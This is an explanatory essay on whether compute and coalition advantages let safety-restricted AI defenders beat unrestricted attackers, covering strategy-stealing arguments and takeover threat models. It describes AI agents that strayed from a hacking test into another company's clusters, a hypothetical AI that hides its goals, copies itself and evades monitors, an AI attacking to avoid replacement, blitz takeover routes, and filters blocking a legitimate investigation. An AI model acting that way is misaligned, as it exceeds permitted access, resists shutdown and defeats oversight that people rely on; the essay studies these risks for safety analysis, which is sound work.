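# Whether compute, resource and coalition advantages can offset the handicap of safety restrictions

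## The contest and what decides it

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) limit what their systems may do. A *restricted AI* refuses some tasks, defers to humans or pursues only limited goals, for the sake of safety. An *unrestricted AI* runs without such limits, whether a human attacker directs it or it acts on its own. In a serious conflict between the two, the restricted side has a handicap. But it may also have far more resources, if the states and companies that keep restrictions control most of the world's chips, money and institutions. People who have thought hard about AI safety disagree about whether those resources make up for the handicap.

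A coalition of such states and companies might have twenty times the computing power of a criminal group that wants to shut down the coalition's electricity grid. The coalition's AI refuses to write code that breaks into other people's computers, including the group's. When it finds suspicious software in a substation, it asks an engineer before disconnecting the substation. The group's AI breaks into whatever it can reach without asking anyone. The coalition can run twenty copies of its AI for every one the group runs, but some of those twenty sit idle until an engineer answers.

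### What a restriction is

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, covers refusal, deference and bounded goals. Refusal is the simplest of the three. The models must never help anyone create cyber, biological or nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's most serious prohibitions have "root" status, which means neither users nor business customers can override them.

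*Deference* means letting humans approve, correct or stop what the AI does. Under OpenAI's rules, an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps) works within an agreed scope, which sets the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. The scope also includes a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent stops until a human confirms a new scope. The agent must stay within the scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest.

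A *bounded goal* has limits on its scope, effort or side effects, unlike the goal of maximizing some outcome. OpenAI's models are not allowed to pursue self-preservation or gather computing power, data or credentials as ends in themselves, and they should prefer steps that are easy to reverse.

Hacking, deception, acquiring resources and launching further agents are all prohibited unless the applicable instructions explicitly authorize them. A fight between AI systems might involve any of these, so the exception matters a good deal. A coalition could authorize some of them in advance, and its handicap would then depend on how much it was willing to risk authorizing. Asking for approval more often would not fully solve the problem either. OpenAI warns that people who must confirm trivial steps get used to confirming everything.

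OpenAI admits that its models do not fully match the intended behaviour described in the rulebook. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions and halts anything that looks unauthorized. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action before work resumes; for software connected directly to the model, the task stops. OpenAI expects these checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

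The *alignment tax* is researchers' term for the extra cost, delay or lost performance of a safe system. Developers incur some of it long before any contest. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI raised the security standards for the environments where it trains and tests models, at what it calls "great cost and delays" to its research.

The victim of that incident was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system broke in and moved through several of its computer clusters over a weekend. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the staff first tried other companies' leading commercial models. The requests were full of real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The staff then switched to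 GLM-5.2, an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. With it, they did in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face complained that its attacker "was bound by no usage policy", but it found a substitute and did not report how much time the switch took. It also declined to treat the episode as an argument against safety measures on commercial models. The filters hindered an investigation, so the case does not show how they would affect a defender during a fast attack.

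### Who the attacker might be

A human attacker may have an unrestricted AI that does as it is told. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI experts can easily remove a model's safety training, and that cheaper computing makes this even easier. It predicts that such attackers will target small, custom-built systems that hackers used to ignore because attacking each one took too much manual work.

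The human's AI may instead be unrestricted and unreliable, misreading orders, botching steps or pursuing something nobody asked for. OpenAI saw similar behaviour when it gave GPT-5.6 Sol the hardest tasks from a hacking test and placed decoy targets around them. Without its production safeguards, the model tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests that simulated the original test environment, while Astra never tried to reach them. A criminal whose AI pursues the wrong targets wastes effort and risks exposure. But OpenAI designed these tests to tempt the model, so the 56% figure doesn't show how often an attacker's AI would fail in ordinary use.

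Finally, an AI may act for itself, without human orders. It would then have to earn or steal its own resources. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on whether defensive AI could stop a takeover, describes how such an AI could spread to servers it hacks, manipulate people, and hire others with money from hacked accounts. It would not need to be smarter than its opponents. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs of roughly human ability could come to outnumber humans and control more resources, and could win if they coordinated.

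The Hugging Face attacker is hard to classify. According to the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI revealed five days after the disclosure that the agents were its own. It had been testing an unreleased model on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. OpenAI treats the break-in as unauthorized action by a model, but agents that stray from a test are very different from an AI gathering power for its own ends. The attacking AI also came from a company that any safety-minded coalition would want as a member, which blurs the line between the two sides. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

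### What twenty times the compute buys

Computing power, or *compute*, affects the contest in two ways. *Training compute* is used to make a model, and more of it generally produces a more capable one. *Inference compute* is used to run the finished model, and it determines how many copies run and how long each one works. If both sides run the same model and the coalition has twenty times the attacker's inference compute, it can run twenty copies for each one the attacker runs, or run the same number of copies and have each work about twenty times as long.

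A lead in training compute does not keep a capability exclusive. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how better chips and algorithms lower the cost of reaching any given level of capability, so that smaller actors eventually reach it too. The same improvements usually put the largest investors further ahead. Where extra training stops helping much, those investors can still defend themselves by running more or faster copies of their AI. Pilz and his co-authors doubt that this works everywhere, noting that even a very capable AI for predicting proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

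### A bookkeeping inequality

To see where these considerations pull against each other, it helps to write them in one line. The inequality below is an aid made for this discussion and comes from no source. Formal work on the subject has tended to start elsewhere: *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), which models an AI that advises both attackers and defenders, leaves the case of players with unequal computing capacity to future research. The defender leads when

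$$e_D \times r^k > a \times e_A$$

- *r* is the *resource ratio*, the defenders' usable compute, money and labour divided by the attackers'.
- *e_D* and *e_A* are the *retained effectiveness* of defender and attacker: the share of an AI's unrestricted performance that is left after restrictions or unreliability.
- *k* describes how well quantity converts into strength. At *k* = 1, twice the copies give twice the strength. At *k* = 0.5, doubling the strength takes four times the copies.
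- *a* is the attacker's advantage from striking first and choosing the target.

Suppose the coalition has twenty times the attacker's resources (*r* = 20), but safety restrictions halve its effectiveness (*e_D* = 0.5). The attacker's AI is fully obedient (*e_A* = 1), and surprise and choice of target multiply its strength by four (*a* = 4). These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If quantity converts fully into strength (*k* = 1), the coalition's side of the inequality comes to 10 and the attacker's to 4, so the coalition leads. At *k* = 0.5, the same twentyfold advantage multiplies the coalition's strength by only about 4.5. Restrictions halve that to 2.2, and the attacker leads.

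| Case, with *r* = 20 and *a* = 4 | Defender | Attacker | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1, restricted defender, obedient attacking AI | 10 | 4 | Defender |
| *k* = 0.5, restricted defender, obedient attacking AI | 2.2 | 4 | Attacker |
| *k* = 0.5, defender drops all restrictions | 4.5 | 4 | Defender, narrowly |
| *k* = 0.5, attacking AI only half as effective | 2.2 | 2 | Defender, narrowly |

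The effect of a restriction therefore depends heavily on *k*. At *k* = 1 the coalition could fall to just over a fifth of its unrestricted performance and still lead, but at *k* = 0.5 it would have to keep about nine tenths. If it kept only half, it would need more than eight times the attacker's resources to lead at *k* = 1, and more than 64 times at *k* = 0.5. The result also changes if the attacker's AI is unreliable, so it matters who is attacking.

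The value of *a* is in dispute too. Security scholars use the term *offence-defence balance*, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes as the relative investment each side needs to win. In the inequality, that investment depends on all the terms, and *a* is only one of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI built for defence may shift the balance unpredictably, since attackers and defenders can both use a tool that finds software flaws.

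The usual reasons for setting *a* high are that an attacker needs only one working method while the defender must stop them all, that repairs are slow and expensive, and that an attacker loses little when an attempt fails. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists these claims and then reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended live systems. Once the scoring required defenders to keep their services running, the difference between defenders' success and attackers' success in gaining a first foothold was no longer statistically significant. The attacker's advantage is evidently not inevitable. But the contests put both sides under the same constraints and lasted only fifteen minutes. Attacks with several stages often failed to finish in that time, so an attacker with a month might do better.

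The inequality leaves out time. A ten-minute wait for an engineer's approval hardly matters in a year-long campaign, but it could mean losing the grid in a five-minute attack. The resource ratio can also change during a conflict, for instance when an AI acting for itself takes over the computers it has hacked. Surprise is hard to represent too, because *a* is a fixed number. A large reserve of copies helps little against a method that none of them is watching for, at least until somebody notices it.

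A more serious omission is irreversible losses. The inequality shows which side is stronger overall, but a stronger defender can still lose once. If it has a 99% chance of winning each of a hundred independent encounters, its chance of winning all of them is about 37%. Those odds are tolerable when a defeat means a stolen database, but not when it means an engineered pandemic. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes this point in its "single domain theorem", which holds that if the attacker can win in any one field sufficient for a takeover, strength in other fields does not save the defender.

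The debate has three main positions. *The strategy-stealing assumption*, by alignment researcher Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019), is the main source for the view that a majority of resources is enough, because humans with AI on their side could match whatever strategy an equally resourced hostile AI might use. Others argue that outnumbered, unrestricted attackers can still win, since they may break laws that bind the defenders and may need only one decisive success. A third view is that deference and bounded goals need not be much of a handicap, because an AI can compete hard for resources and still let humans decide what to use them for.

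## The case that a majority of resources is enough

Suppose a hostile AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Christiano hopes that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then end up serving human purposes. He bases this on a mathematical result by Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher. On this argument, humans only have to be able to do what the AI does, in many places at once, and don't have to outwit it.

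### Ninety-nine groups against one

Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* concerns games in which players compete for shares of a total fixed at one. Each player chooses an action and receives a share of zero or more. The shares may also depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows in advance. The games are *symmetric*, meaning that if two players swapped actions, they would also swap shares.

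Now let humans control 99 of 100 players and the AI control one.

1. The AI chooses its action by some method, which may involve chance.
2. The humans split into 99 groups, each as large as the AI's side. Every group independently uses the AI's method.
3. All 100 players now use the same method under rules that treat them alike, so each can expect the same share.
4. The shares add up to one. Each player therefore expects 1%, and the humans together expect 99%.

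More generally, a coalition that outnumbers its opponents by at least *k* to one, where *k* is a whole number, can secure an expected share of at least *k*/(*k* + 1). A coalition with twenty times the attacker's resources could expect at least 20/21, or about 95%.

The humans don't need to know hidden facts about the world, such as which technology will prove decisive. If the AI has guessed correctly, the groups that copy its method also copy its guess. Taylor also considers that a small group may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse. Her strategy still works in that case, because people only have to coordinate within each group, and no group is larger than the AI's side.

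A minority has no such guarantee. To prove this, Taylor describes a game in which everyone picks a number and the players who chose the most common number split the whole prize. The majority can agree on a randomly chosen number. With a thousand numbers to choose from, each outsider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing it. The majority can always split into groups the size of the minority, but the minority has no way to become a majority.

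The guarantee is weaker when the larger side doesn't divide evenly. In one game, five people each pick red or blue, everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group splits the money. Two allies can always profit by picking different colours. If the other three all pick blue, the ally who picked red collects four dollars and the other ally loses one. If the three split two to one, the allies still come out 50 cents ahead. Converted into shares of a fixed total, the three players get only half, exactly what Taylor's theorem guarantees them, although they make up 60% of the group. This problem doesn't arise at 99 to one, because nobody is left over.

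An expected share is also only an average, so an expected 99% could mean that humans are certain to keep 99% of their influence, or that they have a 99% chance of keeping all of it and a 1% chance of losing it all. Taylor's theorem does not distinguish between these cases, though the difference matters to anyone worried about extinction.

Taylor's own main reservation is that humans must know the AI's strategy well enough to copy it. Which actions work also depends on an agent's circumstances, since an AI that has broken into a particular data centre has options that a group on another continent lacks. The humans would therefore have to copy the AI's general way of turning a situation into resources, and Taylor admits that it isn't obvious how to infer this from another agent's behaviour.

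### The strategy-stealing assumption

To extend the argument from games to the real world, Christiano needs a premise he calls the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Under this assumption, for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what humans want) could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. The humans don't have to literally copy the AI's strategy, as long as they have one that works about as well.

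*Flexible influence* means resources and power whose use people can decide later. Christiano wants humans to have it because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that only wants paperclips could start turning steel into paperclips today, and humans would gain nothing by copying it. But *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* points out that this wouldn't make the AI more powerful either. If it had 10% of humanity's power and spent it all on paperclips, humanity would lose only that 10%. The dangerous strategies are those that make a small share grow, and they tend to involve money, computers and allies, which humans can use too.

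The same essay illustrates the assumption with hedge funds. A fund with $1 million accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. It splits the remaining $900,000 among nine smaller funds, which invest just as the competitor does. All ten should earn about the same return, so the original owner keeps 90% of the money. That share would shrink if the nine funds earned lower returns than the competitor. For example, if two firms start with $50 each, and one doubles its money every year while the other triples it, the faster firm owns about 88% of the total after five years.

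Copying can fail because the competitor hides its strategy, or because the fund understands the strategy but lacks the skill to carry it out. Detailed knowledge can make up for missing skill. A fund with the competitor's source code and data could run the competitor's trading system without having engineers who could design one. Safety restrictions are harder to overcome, because a coalition's AI will refuse to carry out an attack even if the coalition understands it perfectly and has all the chips and engineers it needs.

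Commenting on Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggested that the assumption was really a goal for researchers to make true, rather than a description of the world. Christiano replied that he meant it as a premise for other arguments, but agreed that the goal deserved its own name. Wei Dai also doubted that an AI that defers to human mistakes could compete in the long run. That objection concerns deference more than the value of holding a majority of resources.

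### Where copying breaks down

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most basic is that humans might not learn to build AI that does what they want, in which case they couldn't use AI to copy anything. Six of the others matter especially for a majority that has such AI but restricts it.

Humans are fragile. They want to stay alive, and their AI may also need them alive to find out what they want. An AI with a fixed goal does not need to consult living people. It could release an engineered plague without harming itself, and humans would have no equivalent weapon. But an AI is vulnerable too, because it depends on power stations and computer hardware that humans may be able to destroy.

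An attacker can exploit the same dependence through persuasion. If an AI serves whatever its owners want, changing their minds can redirect it. People could protect themselves by cutting off contact with the outside world, but few would want to. Some goals may also be easier to argue for than others, which would help whoever holds them.

Taylor's mathematics does not cover threats of destruction, because her players compete for a total that never shrinks. A real attacker can threaten to destroy things that both sides value unless it gets its way. The side that cares less about the damage can threaten this more convincingly, and the outcome of the bargaining is hard to predict.

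Recklessness may be the clearest case of a strategy that a majority can carry out but shouldn't. Suppose an AI with 1% of the world's influence can double its share by running an experiment that has a 5% chance of killing everyone and destroying the AI. Its expected share rises from 1% to 1.9%, so it goes ahead. If 99 human groups each ran an equally dangerous experiment, humanity's chance of surviving them all would be under 1%. These numbers are only illustrative, but copying a strategy can be ruinous even when every copy works as well as the original.

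A simple goal makes coordination easier. A single AI, or many copies of it, can agree on what to do next while governments are still arguing about who should pay. Taylor's strategy reduces this problem because only people in the same small group must cooperate. But preventing a pandemic benefits even those who contribute nothing, so a small hostile group can leave the majority to pay for all of it.

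Finally, most people would not commit murder or fraud to gain influence, even for a good purpose. Refusals build some of these scruples into the AI itself, so a restricted majority deliberately gives up certain strategies. How much it loses depends on whether lawful strategies work nearly as well. Companies and governments gather most of their wealth lawfully, which gives some reason for hope in a long economic contest, but there are fewer lawful equivalents to a sudden attack on a power grid.

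Christiano still thinks the assumption is a good enough approximation to reason with, though not strictly true. In the discussion of his post, he worried that people might not understand or care about the long-term future, and particularly that they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". The majority could then shrink even if it never lost a conflict.

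His example about saving shows how a failure can be real and still leave most of the argument standing. Suppose humans invest only a tenth of their resources in the long-term future and use the rest to live well now, while the AI invests everything. The humans' 99% becomes an effective 9.9%, against the AI's 1%. The AI's share of the total investment is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + 9.9} \approx 9\%$$

The AI has gained a lot, but humans still have more than 90% of the resources. Christiano calls this gain a "one-time advantage" because both sides' investments can grow at the same rate afterwards. A smaller majority has less room to leave resources uninvested. If a coalition with twenty times the attacker's resources invested only a tenth of them while the attacker invested everything, the attacker's share would rise from about 5% to a third.

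Restrictions could do more damage than spending if they slow growth every year. At the essay's growth rates, a side that doubles its resources annually would lose a 99-to-one lead over a side that triples them in a little over eleven years. Christiano's approximation is therefore much safer if restrictions take up a fixed share of resources than if they slow their growth.

### Attempts at a precise definition

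Later writers tried to say exactly what the assumption requires. In *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* (2020), Evan Hubinger applied the idea to a single AI system and asked whether a method of building AI works equally well for every goal people might want to give it.

To measure this, he imagines ranking all possible actions by how well they serve a goal. A simple device then picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the list. The smaller *q* is, the better the device performs. Once *q* is small enough that the device performs as well as the AI, the AI's *optimization power* is

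$$-\log_2 q$$

An AI that performs as well as a random pick from the top 1/1,024 of actions has 10 bits of optimization power, because halving the set of actions ten times leaves 1/1,024 of it. A method of building AI is compatible with strategy-stealing if the AI's optimization power varies little between goals.

Hubinger imagines an AI that sincerely tries to do whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asks. Pichai wants Google to make money, but presumably he also wants other people to be happy and the world to be in good shape. If the AI is much better at making money than at serving his other goals, he may give it more and more power to make money, and those other goals will lose out. Competition from companies with similar systems might leave him little choice. In this way, humans could lose much of what they care about even if they controlled every computer in the world.

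Hubinger suspects that current training methods favour goals that are easy to measure. If he is right, an attacker may get more out of the same AI than a defender does, because it is much easier to check whether someone has broken into a computer than whether a whole country is safe.

*Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) is more sceptical. It traces the term "strategy-stealing" to a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists. The proof requires that both players have the same moves and take turns, and neither condition holds in a conflict with AI.

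According to the post, Taylor's theorems are too weak to support Christiano's wider claim, and making the assumption true in practice is "basically impossible". But the post still uses the idea as a guide to intuition. Success in a contest often depends mainly on one resource, and if everyone knows how to use that resource well, nobody has to copy anyone else's strategy. Compute might be such a resource, in which case a coalition with most of the world's chips could run more AI on its own defence without learning how the attacker thinks.

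### Defending without copying

Christiano's last point is that a majority can also stop a minority directly, for example by coordinating to shut down unaligned AI, so his case depends much less on his assumption. This is more useful to a restricted coalition than Taylor's theorem, because the coalition's AI can help trace a hostile system and cut off its electricity without deceiving anyone or breaking into anything. But the coalition has to find the system first, and symmetry no longer guarantees that it will succeed.

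Better protection might make finding every attacker less important. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for this approach in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its worse ending, the leading AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the scenario gives one AI enormous powers while everybody else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can transform the landscape by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then.

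He puts rough numbers on defence against disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, tests that immediately alert people when they are infected by 3, and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission 18-fold. A patient who would otherwise infect fifteen people would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. The factors are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works just as well when the others are in place. But the example illustrates how several imperfect defences can combine into a strong one, and none of them requires an AI to break safety rules.

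Buterin also expects software security to favour defenders eventually. An attacker with exclusive access to a superhuman bug-finding AI would find many flaws at first, but once developers have similar tools, they can find the flaws before releasing their software. He concedes that most security experts are less optimistic. He also wants people to have a personal AI that guards against persuasion by checking what they are told. It could be slightly weaker than the persuader's AI, since the person and the AI would be working together.

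This case depends on conditions that could fail. Local authorities must control their own physical security, the leading AI must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once, and people must still want to defend themselves. The AI that builds the defences must also be on the defenders' side, because if the second-strongest AI secretly cooperates with the strongest, it can install filters that don't work. Buterin calls his arguments speculative, and he still wants to slow the arrival of superintelligent AI to give people more time to prepare.

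Buterin's defenders are weaker than their attacker, so a coalition that is richer than its attackers should find defense easier. His argument about deterrence carries over less well. He thinks a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, since it has a lot to lose. A small criminal group or a cornered AI would be harder to deter and might attack anyway, though the filters would still protect people from it.

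Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a simpler version of the case in an interview that appears in Perrigo's *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*. When asked about a human who gives an AI the urge to dominate, he answered, "It's my good AI against your bad AI", and said the good AIs would be smarter. He compared them to police and armies. The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if anyone could download powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly on force.

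The comparison only partly supports LeCun. American police keep the upper hand over armed criminals but don't prevent every shooting, and a single attack with an engineered disease could do far more harm than a gun. LeCun also assumes that the smarter AI will help defenders when they need it, but the leading commercial models did not help Hugging Face's investigators.

LeCun and Buterin both want many people to have capable AI. LeCun considers the concentration of power in a few companies' closed systems "a much bigger danger than everything else" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Buterin argues that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, and he sees open-weight models as one way to prevent that. Wide access would give the coalition many independent defenders and protect it against the failure of any one member's AI. But it would also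 give attackers models closer in quality to the coalition's own, so the coalition would have to rely more on the number of copies it can run and on whatever else its money and institutions can provide.

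## The case that outnumbered, unrestricted attackers can still win

Taylor's theorem applies to games whose rules are the same for every player. Pessimists object that attackers and defenders would face very different conditions in a real fight, so a large majority could still lose. Steve Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, makes this case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. He argues that even powerful AGIs on humanity's side would often fail to stop hostile ones, because attack has advantages over defence, people don't trust good AGIs enough to let them act freely, and defenders run short of resources.

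### Advantages that numbers don't cancel

Destroying something is usually easier than protecting it. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd says that Byrnes concentrates on ruthless attacks by an AGI before anyone has time to secure the world's networks, especially attacks that set off a nuclear war. An attacker that can set off such a war needs no weapons of its own. In a comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Herd calls nuclear weapons "the gun humanity has pointed at its own head". In a simple count of resources, those weapons would count toward the defenders' strength.

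But a nuclear war would also wreck the power stations and chip factories that an AI depends on. Starting one makes sense only for an attacker that has its own supplies or doesn't care whether it survives. The nuclear-armed states, of which there are only nine, can also reduce the danger by keeping launch decisions away from networked computers.

Attackers can also lie and steal. Theft is especially useful to the smaller side because it adds to the attacker's resources while reducing the coalition's. If a coalition has twenty times the attacker's computing power and the attacker steals 5% of it, the ratio falls from 20 to 9.5. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that law-abiding AI can't crowd attackers out of theft, as it might in an ordinary market. But to draw level, the attacker would have to steal almost half of the coalition's computing power before anyone noticed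 and cut it off.

Replying in a forum to a list of a hostile AGI's advantages, Max Ra expected people to be very hostile towards any AGI that they hadn't verified to be good, or that turned out to lie, cheat or steal. That hostility should make it harder for such an AGI to find customers, partners and computers to rent, but it helps much less against one that lies well enough to pass as trustworthy.

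Distrust also hampers the defenders' own AI. An AI that protects a whole country's computers needs access to all of them and the authority to disconnect them. That access would also let it shut the country down, so people have good reason to refuse if they can't check its goals. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that the public backlash against an AI that broke the law would grow with the AI's power. In the extreme case, a defensive AI might have to take over the world before it could break even a minor law, which would defeat its purpose of preventing a takeover.

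Some people on the defenders' side already have this kind of authority. A grid operator, for example, can disconnect a substation without giving any AI new powers. The same essay lists money, staff, communication channels, public credibility and help from the authorities among the resources a defensive AI may lawfully have, though its powers would depend on whether it worked for a company, the police or an army. Distrust therefore hurts defenders most when an attack moves faster than the people in charge can respond.

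The commenter whom Max Ra answered also raised the coordination problem on Christiano's list. Much defensive work doesn't require agreement. A hospital, for example, can repair its own software without asking other hospitals. Agreement is needed when the threat comes from a data centre in another country, or when somebody has to pay for shared protection. The problem of shared protection could also leave the richer side short of resources, because most of a coalition's chips would be serving paying customers and each owner would prefer that somebody else's chips were used for defence.

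### The remedies Byrnes has left

Buterin would answer much of this with secure software, cleaner air and wide access to AI. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. He sees three remaining possibilities:

- Somebody forcibly prevents everyone from creating AGI.
- People build friendly AGIs that are not *corrigible*, meaning that they don't let humans correct or stop them, and rely on these AGIs for defence.
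- After an AGI has caused a catastrophe, people build a massive defence system against all AGIs.

Byrnes considers all of these unlikely. AGI that is both safe and powerful enough is hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use it aggressively, and mistakes in doing so could be disastrous. A restricted coalition has further reasons to dislike these options. It would be giving up deference in order to win if it relied on AGIs that nobody could correct, and waiting for a catastrophe would mean betting that enough people and industry survived to build the defences.

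A *pivotal act* is a decisive step that stops others from building dangerous AI. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* objects to one version, in which a team with safe AGI forcibly shuts down every other AGI project. It argues that the reasoning behind this plan is flawed and that believing in it harms the institutions that do. One likely harm is that a company openly planning to disable its rivals would give them a reason to attack first.

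A majority of states could instead act first by passing laws. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that governments could block AI projects fairly easily before deployment, without using any AI, if they had political support. In 2025 it said this support was missing, mainly because too few people understood the danger. Laws would also do little about a project that officials couldn't find. But Byrnes's remedies look less hopeless if the majority acts while its opponents are small and still need chips, electricity and staff.

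### A slow takeover and a fast one

That essay, by Otto Barten and Sammy Martin, describes two ways an AI might take over. In the slow version, the AI works throughout the economy, and perhaps in government and the military, while hiding its goals. People come to depend on it, and it gains control of factories and robots. It strikes only when it can overcome human resistance quickly, for example with an engineered disease or a large robot force.

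The coalition's greater resources could make it more vulnerable if its own model is secretly hostile. If it runs twenty copies of the model for every one its enemies run, all twenty are additional attackers. Christiano's argument about majorities doesn't cover this case, because it depends on humans having AI on their side.

Barten and Martin call the fast version a "blitz". The AI may be superhuman at something like hacking, but it plans only about as well as a person. It breaks out during or shortly after development and attacks power, finance and communications. It might also sabotage nuclear reactors, get people to make known pathogens, or blackmail huge numbers of people. The chaos would give it time to gather resources and use payments or threats to get people to build robots.

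An AI might attack despite long odds if it expected its developers to shut it down anyway, wanted something less than control of the world, or overestimated its chances. The essay cites Toby Ord's point that a model facing replacement within months may not be able to wait until victory is certain. This would help the defenders, because a weak AI that attacks early will probably fail, and its failure would warn everyone else.

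A patient AI has to stay hidden while it is weak, and the steps that make it stronger can expose it. Barten and Martin illustrate this with LogiCore-7, an imaginary AI that manages logistics and secretly seeks more control over its network. After passing its safety tests, it copies itself into neighbouring systems, claiming that this makes them more reliable, and exploits small flaws in the computers that run its partners' warehouses. Checks on the AI itself find nothing wrong. But a separate security team notices unusual encrypted traffic, and another monitoring system detects that LogiCore-7 is using too much computing power to copy itself. People compare the two warnings, isolate its servers and shut it down.

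The story is invented, so the defenders' victory proves little. Still, it shows that they would need monitors the AI hasn't compromised and people who can act quickly on an ambiguous warning. Money can buy more monitors, but if they run on the same hostile model, they may all fail to raise an alarm.

### When one domain is enough

The essay's single domain theorem is true by definition, because an attacker who wins in one domain sufficient for takeover has won. Whether any single domain is sufficient is a harder question. For a domain to be sufficient, the attacker would have to be able to win there without getting past defences in other domains, and the victory would have to give it what it wanted.

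In the essay's example, an AI escapes from its training environment and persuades someone to copy it onto a computer that controls a weapon of mass destruction. The AI then fires the weapon and threatens to do so again unless people obey. This plan involves computer security, persuasion, weapons security and political bargaining, and defenders can stop it at any one of these steps. If each step has an independent 50% chance of working, the whole plan works only about 6% of the time.

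But the attacker can choose its plan. If it could try twenty unrelated plans, each with the same 6% chance of succeeding, at least one would work about 72% of the time. This is the best reason to take the single-domain claim seriously, since defenders may be well protected against nearly every plan and still lose to one.

Real plans are seldom unrelated, though. If all twenty start with the same escape, which succeeds half the time, the attacker's overall chance of success falls to about 47%. If defenders cut the chance of escape to 5%, the attacker's chance drops below 5%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the defending majority should probably spend heavily on blocking steps that many plans share. The attacker also can't count on twenty attempts, because one failure may expose it.

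How much the attacker needs to win also depends on its goal. A cyberattack could black out a continent, but engineers could restart the power stations, and the attacker would still not control the population. An AI that killed most of humanity with a disease would need robots to keep its own electricity running. An attacker that only wants destruction doesn't need to control people or keep itself running, so a single domain is much more likely to be enough. Barten and Martin suggest that making an extremely deadly biological weapon might be sufficient.

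They also rate biology as the domain that most strongly favours attackers today, and computer security as moderately favourable to attackers. They rate mass persuasion, physical security and competition for economic resources as unclear or dependent on the circumstances. They call these ratings speculative, and further investment could change them. Like Buterin, they recommend several overlapping defences. They conclude that the balance between offence and defence remains uncertain, and that humanity might face an existential threat even if researchers solved technical alignment.

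In the discussion of the essay, Barten suggested planning for both possibilities, since experts disagree about how powerful AI will become and how it might threaten people. Herd was more pessimistic, and thought such defences could work against AGI but would add only months or years of safety against a superintelligent AI.

### Obedient AI in many hands

Even if solving alignment made AIs obey their owners, the owners could still use them to attack others. Michael Nielsen (2025), of the Astera Institute, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligent AI will give people, along with easier access to dangerous technologies. On this view, people who dismiss the danger because they find a rogue AI implausible overlook the larger problem.

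Herd describes how a world full of obedient AIs could end in disaster:

1. The first AGIs follow their owners' orders. Obedience is probably easier to build than good values, and people who run AGI projects tend to like power.
2. Nobody uses an early AGI to stop the others. Doing so would mean sabotaging rival projects and then monitoring the world for new ones, which could fail or lead to a nuclear war.
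3. More and more people acquire AGIs, which become able to improve their own intelligence repeatedly.
4. Somebody orders an AGI to hide, build factories that can copy themselves, and keep improving until it can defeat everyone else.

Herd compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, even though everyone would be better off if nobody attacked. Because there is no second round, players can't deter an attack by threatening to retaliate later.

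The danger grows with the number of owners. If each owner has an independent 1% chance per year of ordering an attack, then with nine owners, as many as there are nuclear-armed states, the chance that at least one does so is about 9% within a year and about 60% within ten years. With a hundred owners, it is about 63% within a year. Herd thinks a few AIs controlled by different governments could coexist for a while, but not indefinitely.

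He also expects the worst person to attack first, because people with stronger scruples are slower to risk mass destruction, even when an aggressive move would win. A coalition could therefore have the strongest AI and still lose because it waited.

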